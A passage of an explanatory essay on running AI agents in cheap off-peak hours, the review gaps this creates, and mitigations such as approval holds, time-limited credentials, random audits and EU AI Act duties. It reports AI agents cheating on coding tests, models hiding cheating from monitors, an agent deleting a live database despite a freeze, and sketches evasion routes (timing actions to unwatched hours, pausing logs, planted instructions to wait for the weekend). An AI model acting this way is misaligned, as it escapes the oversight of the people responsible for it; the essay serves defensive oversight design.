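but someone who can pick the hour faces only the 10%. The table compares this with two other ways of using the same amount of attention, for a penalty of $1,000.

| How the company spreads its attention | Share of randomly timed mistakes it notices | Chance of notice for someone who picks the hour | Gain above which the step pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in eight known hours, 10% in the rest | 37% | 10% | $100 |
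| 37% in every hour | 37% | 37% | $367 |
| 90% in eight hours drawn secretly each day, 10% in the rest | 37% | 37% | $367 |

Spreading coverage evenly or making it unpredictable removes the advantage of waiting for a quiet hour. Neither change helps the company notice more of the mistakes that happen at random times; it notices 37% of those under all three plans. Nor does either change deter everyone. Someone who stood to gain $500 would go ahead at any hour under the second plan, but under the first would have to wait until the reviewer left.

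An agent makes honest mistakes during the hours it works. If it does 90% of its work in the reviewer's eight hours, the ordinary shift catches 82% of those mistakes, compared with 37% for even coverage. A company that switched to even coverage to deter a deliberate evader would then miss many more honest mistakes. But if an honest agent does all its work in the other 16 hours because computing is cheaper then, the ordinary shift catches only 10% of its mistakes, which is the same chance of being caught that a deliberate evader would face.

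The rule fits people better than it fits AI agents, because an agent can't pay a fine or go to prison. The closest it comes to a penalty is being switched off or retrained to make the action less likely, and it is unclear how much either prospect affects what a given model does. Someone who hijacks an agent has more to lose, since an owner who notices the intrusion will cut off their access.

### Air pollution on unwatched days

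American air pollution monitoring is an unusually good test of the inspection argument on people. The Environmental Protection Agency limits fine particles in the air, but many of its monitoring sites measure them only once every six days, on dates the agency publishes before the year begins. A county that exceeds the limits faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for roads, so local officials have a reason to care about those dates.

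*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021), published in the American Economic Review, compared air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. The monitors ran only one day in six, so Zou used a satellite that passes over each area at about 10:30 every morning and estimates the particles in the air from how much they weaken sunlight.

Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% after a month in which a county's particle level had been above the annual limit, and almost zero where the air had recently been clean.

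Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so they are unlikely to explain the gap. Zou also looked for it in places where nobody had a reason to time pollution around the monitoring calendar. It didn't appear at sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors for other pollutants, most of which followed the same six-day calendar but had no legal limit to enforce. The gap disappeared at 490 sites after they closed.

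Local governments seem to have played a part. When they expect bad air, they can issue warnings asking people to drive less and use less energy. Zou found that these warnings were 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day. The increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, but it is direct evidence of something officials did.

After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days it would have been monitored and hardly changed on the others. The cities had therefore been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than shifting it to the other five. An agent that followed this pattern would be unusually careful during staffed hours and no riskier than normal at night, so anyone who judged it by its daytime work would trust it too much.

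At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and too small to distinguish from zero. The simple inspection rule doesn't explain this, because pollution on an unmonitored day still had no chance of being noticed. Perhaps cutting pollution every third day costs too much to be worthwhile. But Zou still found a response at three-day sites far from any daily monitor, so more frequent checks didn't remove the problem everywhere.

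A secret, random schedule with the same number of measurements would have given every day a one-in-six chance of being checked. The agency preferred a fixed cycle because a random one is more expensive to administer. Measuring every day would have roughly doubled the yearly cost of a site, from $21,000 to $41,000 according to a 1993 estimate. Random checks on an AI agent are probably cheaper than they would have been for the agency, which had to send people to collect filters.

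In a follow-up study, *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) looked for a cruder trick, switching the monitor off. They tested whether monitors tended to be down on days for which local governments had forecast bad air. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found groups with suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas. Zou worked on both papers, so the second isn't an independent check of the first, but it uses a different kind of evidence and points the same way. An agent that could pause its own logging could act unwatched at any hour, without waiting for the night.

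### Ransomware outside office hours

Ransomware criminals, who encrypt a company's files and demand money to unlock them, have much stronger reasons than a city government to avoid notice, and they pick their hours more decisively. *Nowhere, man* (2026), the yearly report from the security firm Sophos, draws on 661 break-ins that the firm's staff handled between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers launched 88% of the ransomware outside business hours in the victims' local time.

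For someone who works 40 hours, 76% of the week falls outside working hours, so a report that three quarters of attacks come after hours would not show that attackers prefer those hours. Sophos counts 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., Monday to Friday, as working hours, which leaves 70% of the week outside them. Since 88% of launches fell in that 70%, launches were about three times as frequent per hour outside working hours as during them.

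The attackers usually had time to choose when to act. When they stole data, they typically did so about 79 hours after breaking in. Of these thefts, 79% happened outside business hours, a smaller share than for encryption. Attackers may have timed encryption more carefully because it is harder to hide. Staff notice it as soon as they can't open their files, whereas copying can go unseen at any hour.

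But part of the pattern may come from which attacks reached Sophos as ransomware cases. If criminals tried at random hours, and staff stopped 68% of the attempts made during working hours and none of the others, 88% of the remaining attacks would also fall outside working hours. Some criminals may also be attacking during their own working day in another time zone. These explanations could account for some of the difference, but probably not all of it, because the attacks were in 70 countries and the busiest hours were 11 p.m. to 3 a.m. in the victim's local time.

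Sophos found that ransomware launches were spread almost evenly over the week, with slightly more on Thursdays and Fridays. Semperis' *Ransomware Holiday Risk Report* (2025), a survey of 1,500 IT and security professionals by another security firm, gives a figure of 52% for weekends and holidays, which make up about 31% of the year (104 weekend days and roughly ten public holidays).

| Finding | Share of cases | Share of the time | Rate compared with all other times |
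|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware launched outside business hours (Sophos) | 88% | 70% | 3.1 times |
| Data stolen outside business hours (Sophos) | 79% | 70% | 1.6 times |
| Attacks begun between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m. (Sophos) | 37% | 17% | 2.9 times |
| Attacks on weekends and holidays (Semperis) | 52% | 31% | 2.4 times |

The Semperis figure is the weakest of the four because it is unclear what it counts. One passage describes it as a share of attacks and another as a share of the respondents whose organisations had been targets. The difference matters for the base rate. If each organisation had suffered two attacks on random days, the chance that at least one fell on a weekend or holiday would be

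1 − 0.69² ≈ 52%

In that case the survey would show no preference for weekends. Its results also vary by industry, from 36% in energy to 60% in IT and telecommunications, and another Semperis page gives the overall share as 60%. Sophos' investigators worked out the times from the evidence in each case, so their finding of an almost even spread across the week deserves more weight than a survey of people's recollections.

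The survey is more useful on staffing, which respondents can report directly. Of the organisations with a security operations centre (the team that watches for break-ins), 78% cut its staff by at least half on weekends and holidays, and 6% leave it empty. Semperis (2025) says in its press release that 62% did so to protect employees' time off, 47% because they were closed on those days, and 29% because they didn't expect an attack.

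Sophos found fewer launches on Saturdays and Sundays than we would expect if attackers simply chose the times with the lowest staffing. Perhaps many companies have so few people on duty at 1 a.m. on a Wednesday that criminals gain little by waiting for the weekend. Most of Sophos' cases come from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, which are less likely to pay for a night shift.

Both firms benefit commercially from these findings. Semperis sells tools to protect and restore the systems that control employees' access, and Sophos sells the round-the-clock monitoring that its press release recommends (Sophos, 2026). The figures may still be accurate, but neither firm printed the base rates next to them, as a firm with nothing to sell might have done.

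### What is known about AI agents

No published study seems to have counted AI agents' risky actions by hour of the day. Of the three routes, only coincidence has direct evidence for AI agents, and that evidence comes from the products themselves. DeepSeek charges half price during nearly all the hours when a Beijing office is unstaffed, and one add-on for the agent OpenClaw runs jobs with the owner's full privileges at 2 a.m. every night. Nobody has measured how many harmful actions coincidence has moved.

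Single incidents can't show whether agents move risky actions to hours with little supervision. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on a Saturday, but nothing suggests that the model chose the day, and since two days in seven fall on a weekend, the timing could be chance.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) cites the closest result on whether agents could learn to wait for weaker supervision. In that work, by Baker and colleagues, models learned to hide their cheating from monitors that read their reasoning. This shows that training can teach a model to get past a check, but not that a model would learn to do so by choosing when to act, which would require feedback that varied with the hour.

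There is only indirect evidence that agents would choose to move risky actions to hours with little supervision. Some models behave differently when they believe that someone is testing or watching them, and *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found that one model cheated much less when told that its work would be reviewed.

Other results are less clear. Ozer and Nti gave agents coding tasks that they could not finish honestly, and told some of them that a human auditor would review every change. The notice had no reliable effect on cheating. Clarifying what the owner wanted worked far better. Agents that were told in one sentence that the written specification took priority over the tests did not cheat in any of 280 attempts.

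In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) later put similar agents in teams with a shared chat and told half the teams that a human auditor would read it. Those teams cheated somewhat less. When no teammate had spoken up, for example, they cheated 61% of the time instead of 64%. This is weak evidence, because the researchers had not planned the comparison and the notice covered the chat rather than the code. The notice also raised the share of agents that broke a rule against discussing their tasks, from 3.2% to 6.3%. Most of the messages that broke the rule pointed out a faulty test, and some were addressed to the team lead, so the agents may have seen the auditor as someone to report to.

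The differences between models were much larger than the effect of the notice. On these tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, and GPT-5.6 Sol always did. A model that never or always cheats behaves the same at every hour, so only models in between could change their behaviour with the hour.

The hour is also a much weaker clue about supervision than a sentence in the instructions. An agent running at 2 a.m. would have to know the local time, infer that the reviewer was asleep, and conclude that its actions were less likely to be noticed. It might be wrong, because the reviewer could be in another time zone or software could be checking every action. Tools that help an owner would also make the inference easier. For example, a scheduler could use the reviewer's calendar to shorten the wait for review, but an agent could see in the same calendar when the reviewer would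 be away longest.

A hijacker could plant instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, telling it to wait until Saturday night. The agent would not need to work out for itself when supervision is low. The ransomware figures are most relevant to this case, because a human attacker with the same motives still picks the hour. Sophos verified only one use of generative AI by an attacker, a deepfake video, in the cases behind its 2026 report. But those cases end in October 2025, and agents have become far more capable since then.

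Timing by price would make such an attack harder to spot, because a hijacked job at 2 a.m. would be one of many if a company's agents ran every night to save money. If the agents normally worked by day, activity at that hour would be a reason to investigate. Google's deferred queue would give the attacker less control over timing, since its scheduler picks the hour within a 24-hour target. But if the office closes for the weekend, an attacker could submit a job at 6 p.m. on a Friday and no reviewer would be on duty at any point in the next 24 hours.

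## What would keep the savings and close the gaps?

The strongest measure is to let the agent prepare its changes in the cheap hours and hold them until someone who can judge them is on duty. In the earlier database example, this only reduced the saving from 50% to 45%.

### Prepare at 2 a.m., merge after nine

Suppose a coding agent fixes six bugs a night, and the model's work costs $30 at the ordinary price or $15 in the cheap window. The agent starts at 2 a.m., puts each fix on its own branch, runs the tests and finishes by 4 a.m. The engineer arrives at 9 a.m., spends ten minutes reading each fix and merges the good ones by 10 a.m. Before each merge, the agent reruns the tests on the current version of the code, in case a colleague has changed it. If these reruns make up 4% of the model's work and are charged at the ordinary price, the bill is $15.60. Waiting for the engineer's review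 therefore reduces the $15 saving by 60 cents.

Users get the fixes five or six hours later than if the agent had merged them itself at 4 a.m. The delay compared with running the job at full price during the day depends on when the job arrives. If it arrives at 4 p.m., it would finish at 6 p.m., an hour after the engineer left, so most of its fixes would wait until morning anyway. If it arrives at 9 a.m., she could merge the fixes by noon, so waiting for the cheap window saves $14.40 but delays them by almost a day.

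The agent should merge its work only after she approves it, not at a set time. If it merged everything automatically at nine, she might be at her desk but wouldn't have read anything. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's technology and media regulator, recommends denying an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable. Under that rule the owner doesn't need a timetable of nights and public holidays, because the action waits whenever nobody answers.

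The approval should also come from someone who knows the code. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim reported from surveys of software teams that approval by an outside manager or committee slowed releases and was not associated with fewer failures.

The software around the agent has to enforce the hold. Claude Code's scheduled runs push their work to branches whose names begin with "claude/", but a prompt can direct them to another branch. A company can restrict this with branch protection rules on GitHub, the site that stores the code. Anthropic warns that GitHub applies these rules based on the access the owner has connected, so a rule her account can bypass won't stop the agent. Senior engineers are often able to bypass such rules for emergencies. The owner could test whether the rules stop the agent by having it try to push a harmless change to the main branch one afternoon.

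Holding an agent's effects until someone approves them doesn't work when the effects can't wait. A car that can't start charging until its owner approves at 9 a.m. is no use to a driver who leaves at seven. In this case the owner can approve in advance. Octopus publishes its Agile prices a day ahead, so the agent can propose a schedule in the evening, the owner can approve it before bed, and an ordinary timer can carry it out. A trading program can't wait for either kind of approval, because a good price may last only seconds, so it has to rely on limits that people set beforehand.

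Urgent repairs are another exception. If an online shop that earns $500 an hour breaks down at 2 a.m., holding a finished fix until 9 a.m. costs the shop $3,500. Anthropic suggests an arrangement that would suit this case, in which a monitoring tool starts the agent when errors pass a threshold, the agent traces the fault and drafts a fix, and the engineer on call reviews the draft. The engineer still has to wake up, but for less time than if she had to find the fault herself.

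### Different hours for different actions

Holding everything until nine would be excessive for an agent that mostly labels bug reports. An owner can instead sort actions by how hard they are to undo and give each class its own hours. For the database agent, the rules might look like this:

| Action | When the agent may do it | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| Read records, draft a list | Any hour | None needed |
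| Merge duplicates, keeping the originals for 30 days | Any hour, except nights before a day off | Next morning |
| Delete accounts, email customers | Staffed hours | Approval first |
| Change permissions, delete logs | Never | A person does it |

IMDA describes a company that sorts work in a similar way, though without setting hours. Dayos, a business software firm based in Singapore, built an agent to handle its internal IT requests. The company scored every type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Replacing the old ticketing system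 saved $121,000 a year in licences.

The sorting depends on a correct judgement of what can be undone. Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible, and a reviewer audits a sample of such actions "biweekly". If that means every two weeks, an action in the sample waits 168 hours on average for review, three times as long as one taken at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. Dayos could withdraw somebody's access in a minute, but that person would still remember any salaries they had already read.

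Sorting also requires a complete list of what the agent can do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* says the provider's foundational compliance task is an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions. For an agent with six tools, the inventory might take an afternoon. But an agent that controls a web browser can do almost anything a person could do in one, so the owner would have to block whole sites or treat every click as hard to undo.

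A time-limited credential can enforce an agent's permitted hours more reliably than an instruction can. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends limiting permissions to "the exact resources, operations and timeframes needed". A company could give the agent a password for deleting database rows and make it valid only from nine to five on working days. The database would then reject a deletion at 2 a.m., whatever the agent had concluded.

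Time zones can undo this. Claude Code's cloud tasks read a plain custom schedule in UTC, so `0 9 * * 1-5`, which looks like 9 a.m. on weekdays, starts the agent at 4 a.m. in New York in winter. Permitted hours can also create a rush. If every team's agents may delete only from 9 a.m., many will start then, and the owner may need to add random delays.

### Lessons from freezes and staged releases

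Software companies limited risky changes to permitted hours long before they had AI agents. Many declare a change freeze over Christmas, for example, because few people are at work to repair a change that goes wrong.

A freeze can fail if nothing enforces it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to freeze all changes. The freeze existed only in his instructions, and the agent still had access to the database. In response, Replit separated development databases from live ones. More generally, IMDA recommends access controls over prompts, especially for riskier actions.

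A freeze also creates a backlog. Suppose a team's agents prepare ten changes a day, and 2% of them are faulty. On an ordinary day, the chance of releasing at least one fault is 18%. After a freeze of ten working days, a hundred changes are waiting. If the team releases them all on the first day back, the chance rises to 87%, and the team has to work out which of the hundred caused any problem. Releasing twenty a day would clear the backlog in ten working days, even with ten new changes arriving daily. The team would release the same number of faults in total but would have fewer changes to check when something broke.

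In a staged release, a company releases a change to a few users, then waits before releasing it to everyone. The security firm CrowdStrike didn't do this on 19 July 2024, when it sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers at 4:09 a.m. UTC. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate about 8.5 million computers had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. Releasing the update to a small group first would almost certainly have exposed the fault, because the computers failed straight away. CrowdStrike has since staged such updates.

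An agent can stage its work in the same way. The database agent could delete 400 of the 40,000 accounts on Monday and wait until Wednesday before deleting more. If active customers were on the list, some would complain that they couldn't log in. But people who buy once a year wouldn't notice until December. Staging catches only the mistakes that show up during the waiting period, and a mistake like this one could take eleven months to show up.

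### Paying for attention

Some jobs can neither wait for approval nor run unwatched. Adding the expected cost of the review lag to the scheduler's total, as described earlier, shows which of these jobs justify paying a reviewer to be awake.

Suppose a reviewer charges $80 to read six results in an hour at 3 a.m. and, as in the earlier example, each hour before someone looks at a job has an expected cost of 50 cents. For jobs that run at 2 a.m. on a weekday, she cuts the lag from seven hours to about one, which saves an expected $3 a job, or $18 in total. For jobs that run at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, she cuts it from 55 hours to about one, which saves $27 a job, or $162 in total. Paying her makes sense on Saturday but not on a weekday. Weekend review is mainly useful for jobs that can't wait until 2 a.m. on Monday.

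If the company doesn't know in advance when the agents will run, it could limit the scheduler to hours when someone has signed up to oversee them. The agents would miss some discounts, but nobody would have to stay up on a night when no agents run.

Random audits cost less. Software picks runs at random from all hours of the week, and a person reads them in full during the day. Because a run at any hour can be audited, an agent gains less by choosing a quiet one. Random audits are much better at finding repeated mistakes than at preventing a single disaster. If an office reads 5% of its runs and a nightly job makes the same mistake every time, an audit has a 79% chance of reaching it within 30 nights. For a mistake that happens only once, the chance is 5%.

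Companies should also test their reviewers. AESIA's *Human oversight guideline* (2025), from Spain's AI supervisory agency, suggests a mode in which the system makes deliberate errors so that the company can see whether its staff notice them. AESIA would allow this only in a test environment, because a planted error in live use could cause harm. Reviewers who normally face a pile of drafts on Monday morning may do better on a quiet Thursday, so the test should include a pile. IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A company could compare these figures by hour. If the same person rejects 6% of drafts in the afternoon but 1% at nine on Mondays, she is probably skimming the Monday drafts.

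Developers should also test agents at different hours and check whether the timing affects performance, as the cyber agencies advise. An owner could give copies of an agent the same job, with the clock set to 2 p.m. for some and 2 a.m. for others, and compare the risks they take. This is one of the few direct ways to find out whether an agent has learned to prefer unwatched hours.

### Limits, records and expiry dates

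A hard limit can be tight if someone sets it for one specific task. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, has an agent that runs its monthly payroll. According to IMDA, the head of human resources issues a new credential before each cycle. It lists the employee records the agent may use, the rules for expenses, and a ceiling on the total transfer, set at base salaries plus a margin. Special hardware blocks anything outside those terms. If salaries came to $500,000 and the margin were 5%, the agent could overpay by at most $25,000, even if nobody was awake to supervise it. But the ceiling wouldn't stop the agent from swapping two employees' salaries, because the total would stay the same.

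Rule-based checks can cover such details if someone thinks of them beforehand. For home-energy agents, Jonah and colleagues list running times, deadlines, calendar entries, power limits, and duplicate or missing bookings as things to check. In their trials, two of the models invented schedules for impossible requests in 13 runs, and a check on the deadline or power limit would have stopped those schedules before any appliance started. The owner could add permitted hours to this list. The main drawback is that someone has to write the rules and update them when the work changes.

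A record of why the agent chose a time helps an owner notice odd choices. Claude Code's self-paced loops already print the agent's own explanation, but that can be wrong. The scheduler should also save the price list it read, the deadline and the start times it considered, so that the owner can repeat the calculation. If the agent waited until Saturday even though Thursday night was just as cheap, she has a reason to investigate. The record is less useful when the cheapest hour is also the least watched, because an honest agent and an evasive one would choose the same time. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the record, and the cyber agencies want a person to approve any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

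Expiry dates end permissions that people have forgotten they gave. Repeating tasks in a Claude Code session run one last time seven days after they are created, then delete themselves. Anthropic says this "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". But seven days always include a weekend, so a loop that changes things would be safer with an expiry at 5 p.m. on Friday. Anthropic recommends its cloud tasks for work that has to last longer, so the jobs most likely to be forgotten don't have the seven-day limit.

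Permissions, like jobs, need expiry dates. In Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval to run a shell command (a text instruction to the computer) can be permanent for a project. The riskier permission can therefore last longer, since shell commands can do far more damage than most edits. CodeBuddy partly makes up for this by asking for approval again when a command looks suspicious.

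If a company has 50 standing jobs, renewing each one every three months at ten minutes apiece takes about 33 hours a year. If the person renewing them clicks "renew" without reading, the consent is as stale as before. Letting a job expire can also cause harm, for example if it was checking the backups, so the owner needs a warning before the last run.

### Which measure closes which gap

In the table, "closes" applies only to the actions that the measure covers.

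| Measure | Long review lag | Stale consent | Piles of results | Herding | Gaming | Chosen hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold effects until a person approves | Closes | Closes | Worsens | – | – | Closes |
| Permitted hours for each class | Helps | – | Worsens | Worsens | – | Helps |
| Review lag in the scheduler's cost | Helps | – | Worsens | Worsens | – | Helps |
| On-call cover | Helps | Helps | Helps | – | – | Helps |
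| Random audits at all hours | Helps | – | – | – | Helps | Helps |
| Hard limits and rule-based checks | – | Helps | Helps | – | Helps | Helps |
| Recorded reasons for the time | – | – | – | – | Helps | Helps |
| Expiry dates | – | Helps | – | – | – | – |
| Random delay | – | – | – | Helps | – | – |

Three of the measures make piles of unreviewed work larger because they send more work to the same morning. A scheduler that avoids weekend lag, for instance, will move many jobs to 2 a.m. on Monday. An owner who holds changes for approval should also cap the number of drafts. If the reviewer has two hours each morning and needs ten minutes for each draft, the agent should stop at twelve.

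The measures in the table do little against gaming, because most of them concern when an agent acts, not how its owner measures savings. Scoring the agent on its whole bill, with no days left out, would help more.

### What European law asks

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of high-risk systems but sets no hours for it. The wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, as of July 2026, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The people overseeing them must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something goes wrong, override its output and stop it safely. They must also remain aware that people tend to trust such systems too much.

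If a high-risk agent works at 2 a.m., it is in use then, so the natural reading is that effective oversight must be possible at that hour. But a system can be designed to allow oversight without anyone being on duty. Article 26, which covers the organisations that use these systems, requires them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it doesn't mention hours either. Article 14 does say that oversight must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. A regulator could argue that an empty office is part of the context, but no court has tested that inference.

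The article specifies a number of people in only one case. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or another physical feature, at least two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. In practice, this delays action until two people are available. For high-risk uses generally, AESIA's non-binding guide usually recommends human approval before each action and advises against relying on review afterwards, because the harm may be hard to reverse.

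These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. Systems built into regulated products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. The high-risk category probably includes an agent that screens job applicants but not one that tidies a customer database.

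The European Commission has said little specifically about agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, it explains that the existing definitions cover them but calls its own thinking "only preliminary". In January it promised guidance on high-risk systems during 2026, according to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026). The technical standards meant to turn Article 14 into engineering requirements have been delayed until late 2026, and Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* argues that they should explicitly cover oversight of agents. A standard could usefully specify what happens when a high-risk agent needs a decision and nobody is on duty.

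### What still waits for a person

A company doesn't need staffed hours for much of an agent's work, because rules and monitoring models run all night. Dayos lets its agent close most IT requests without an engineer, and IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every task becomes impractical at scale. Stability Solutions, a company in IMDA's framework, runs 26 agents around the clock.

Automated checks could prevent much of the harm in the database story. A cap would stop the agent after 500 deletions, a rule could check that a backup exists, and a second model might flag that many of the "unused" accounts had bought something last December. But somebody still has to decide whether a customer who buys once a year counts as unused. That depends on what the company wants, which isn't in the engineer's instruction. The second model might well get this right, but it could also misinterpret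 "unused" in the same way as the first. The cyber agencies recommend requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and also requiring human approval when the stakes are high.

Good checks also create work for people. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a night and the checks stop 1% of them, ten cases will be waiting in the morning. Some will be false alarms, and others will be new situations that no rule covers. If something did go wrong, a person has to decide whether to tell the customers and when to switch the agent back on.

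An owner can let a type of action run at any hour once its record is good enough. The cyber agencies recommend giving agents more independence in steps and taking it back after failures. By the earlier rule of thumb, showing that fewer than one action in 1,000 is harmful takes about 3,000 actions that have all been checked and found harmless. An agent that does 100 such actions a day could complete that many in a month, but checking them at ten minutes each would take a person 500 hours.
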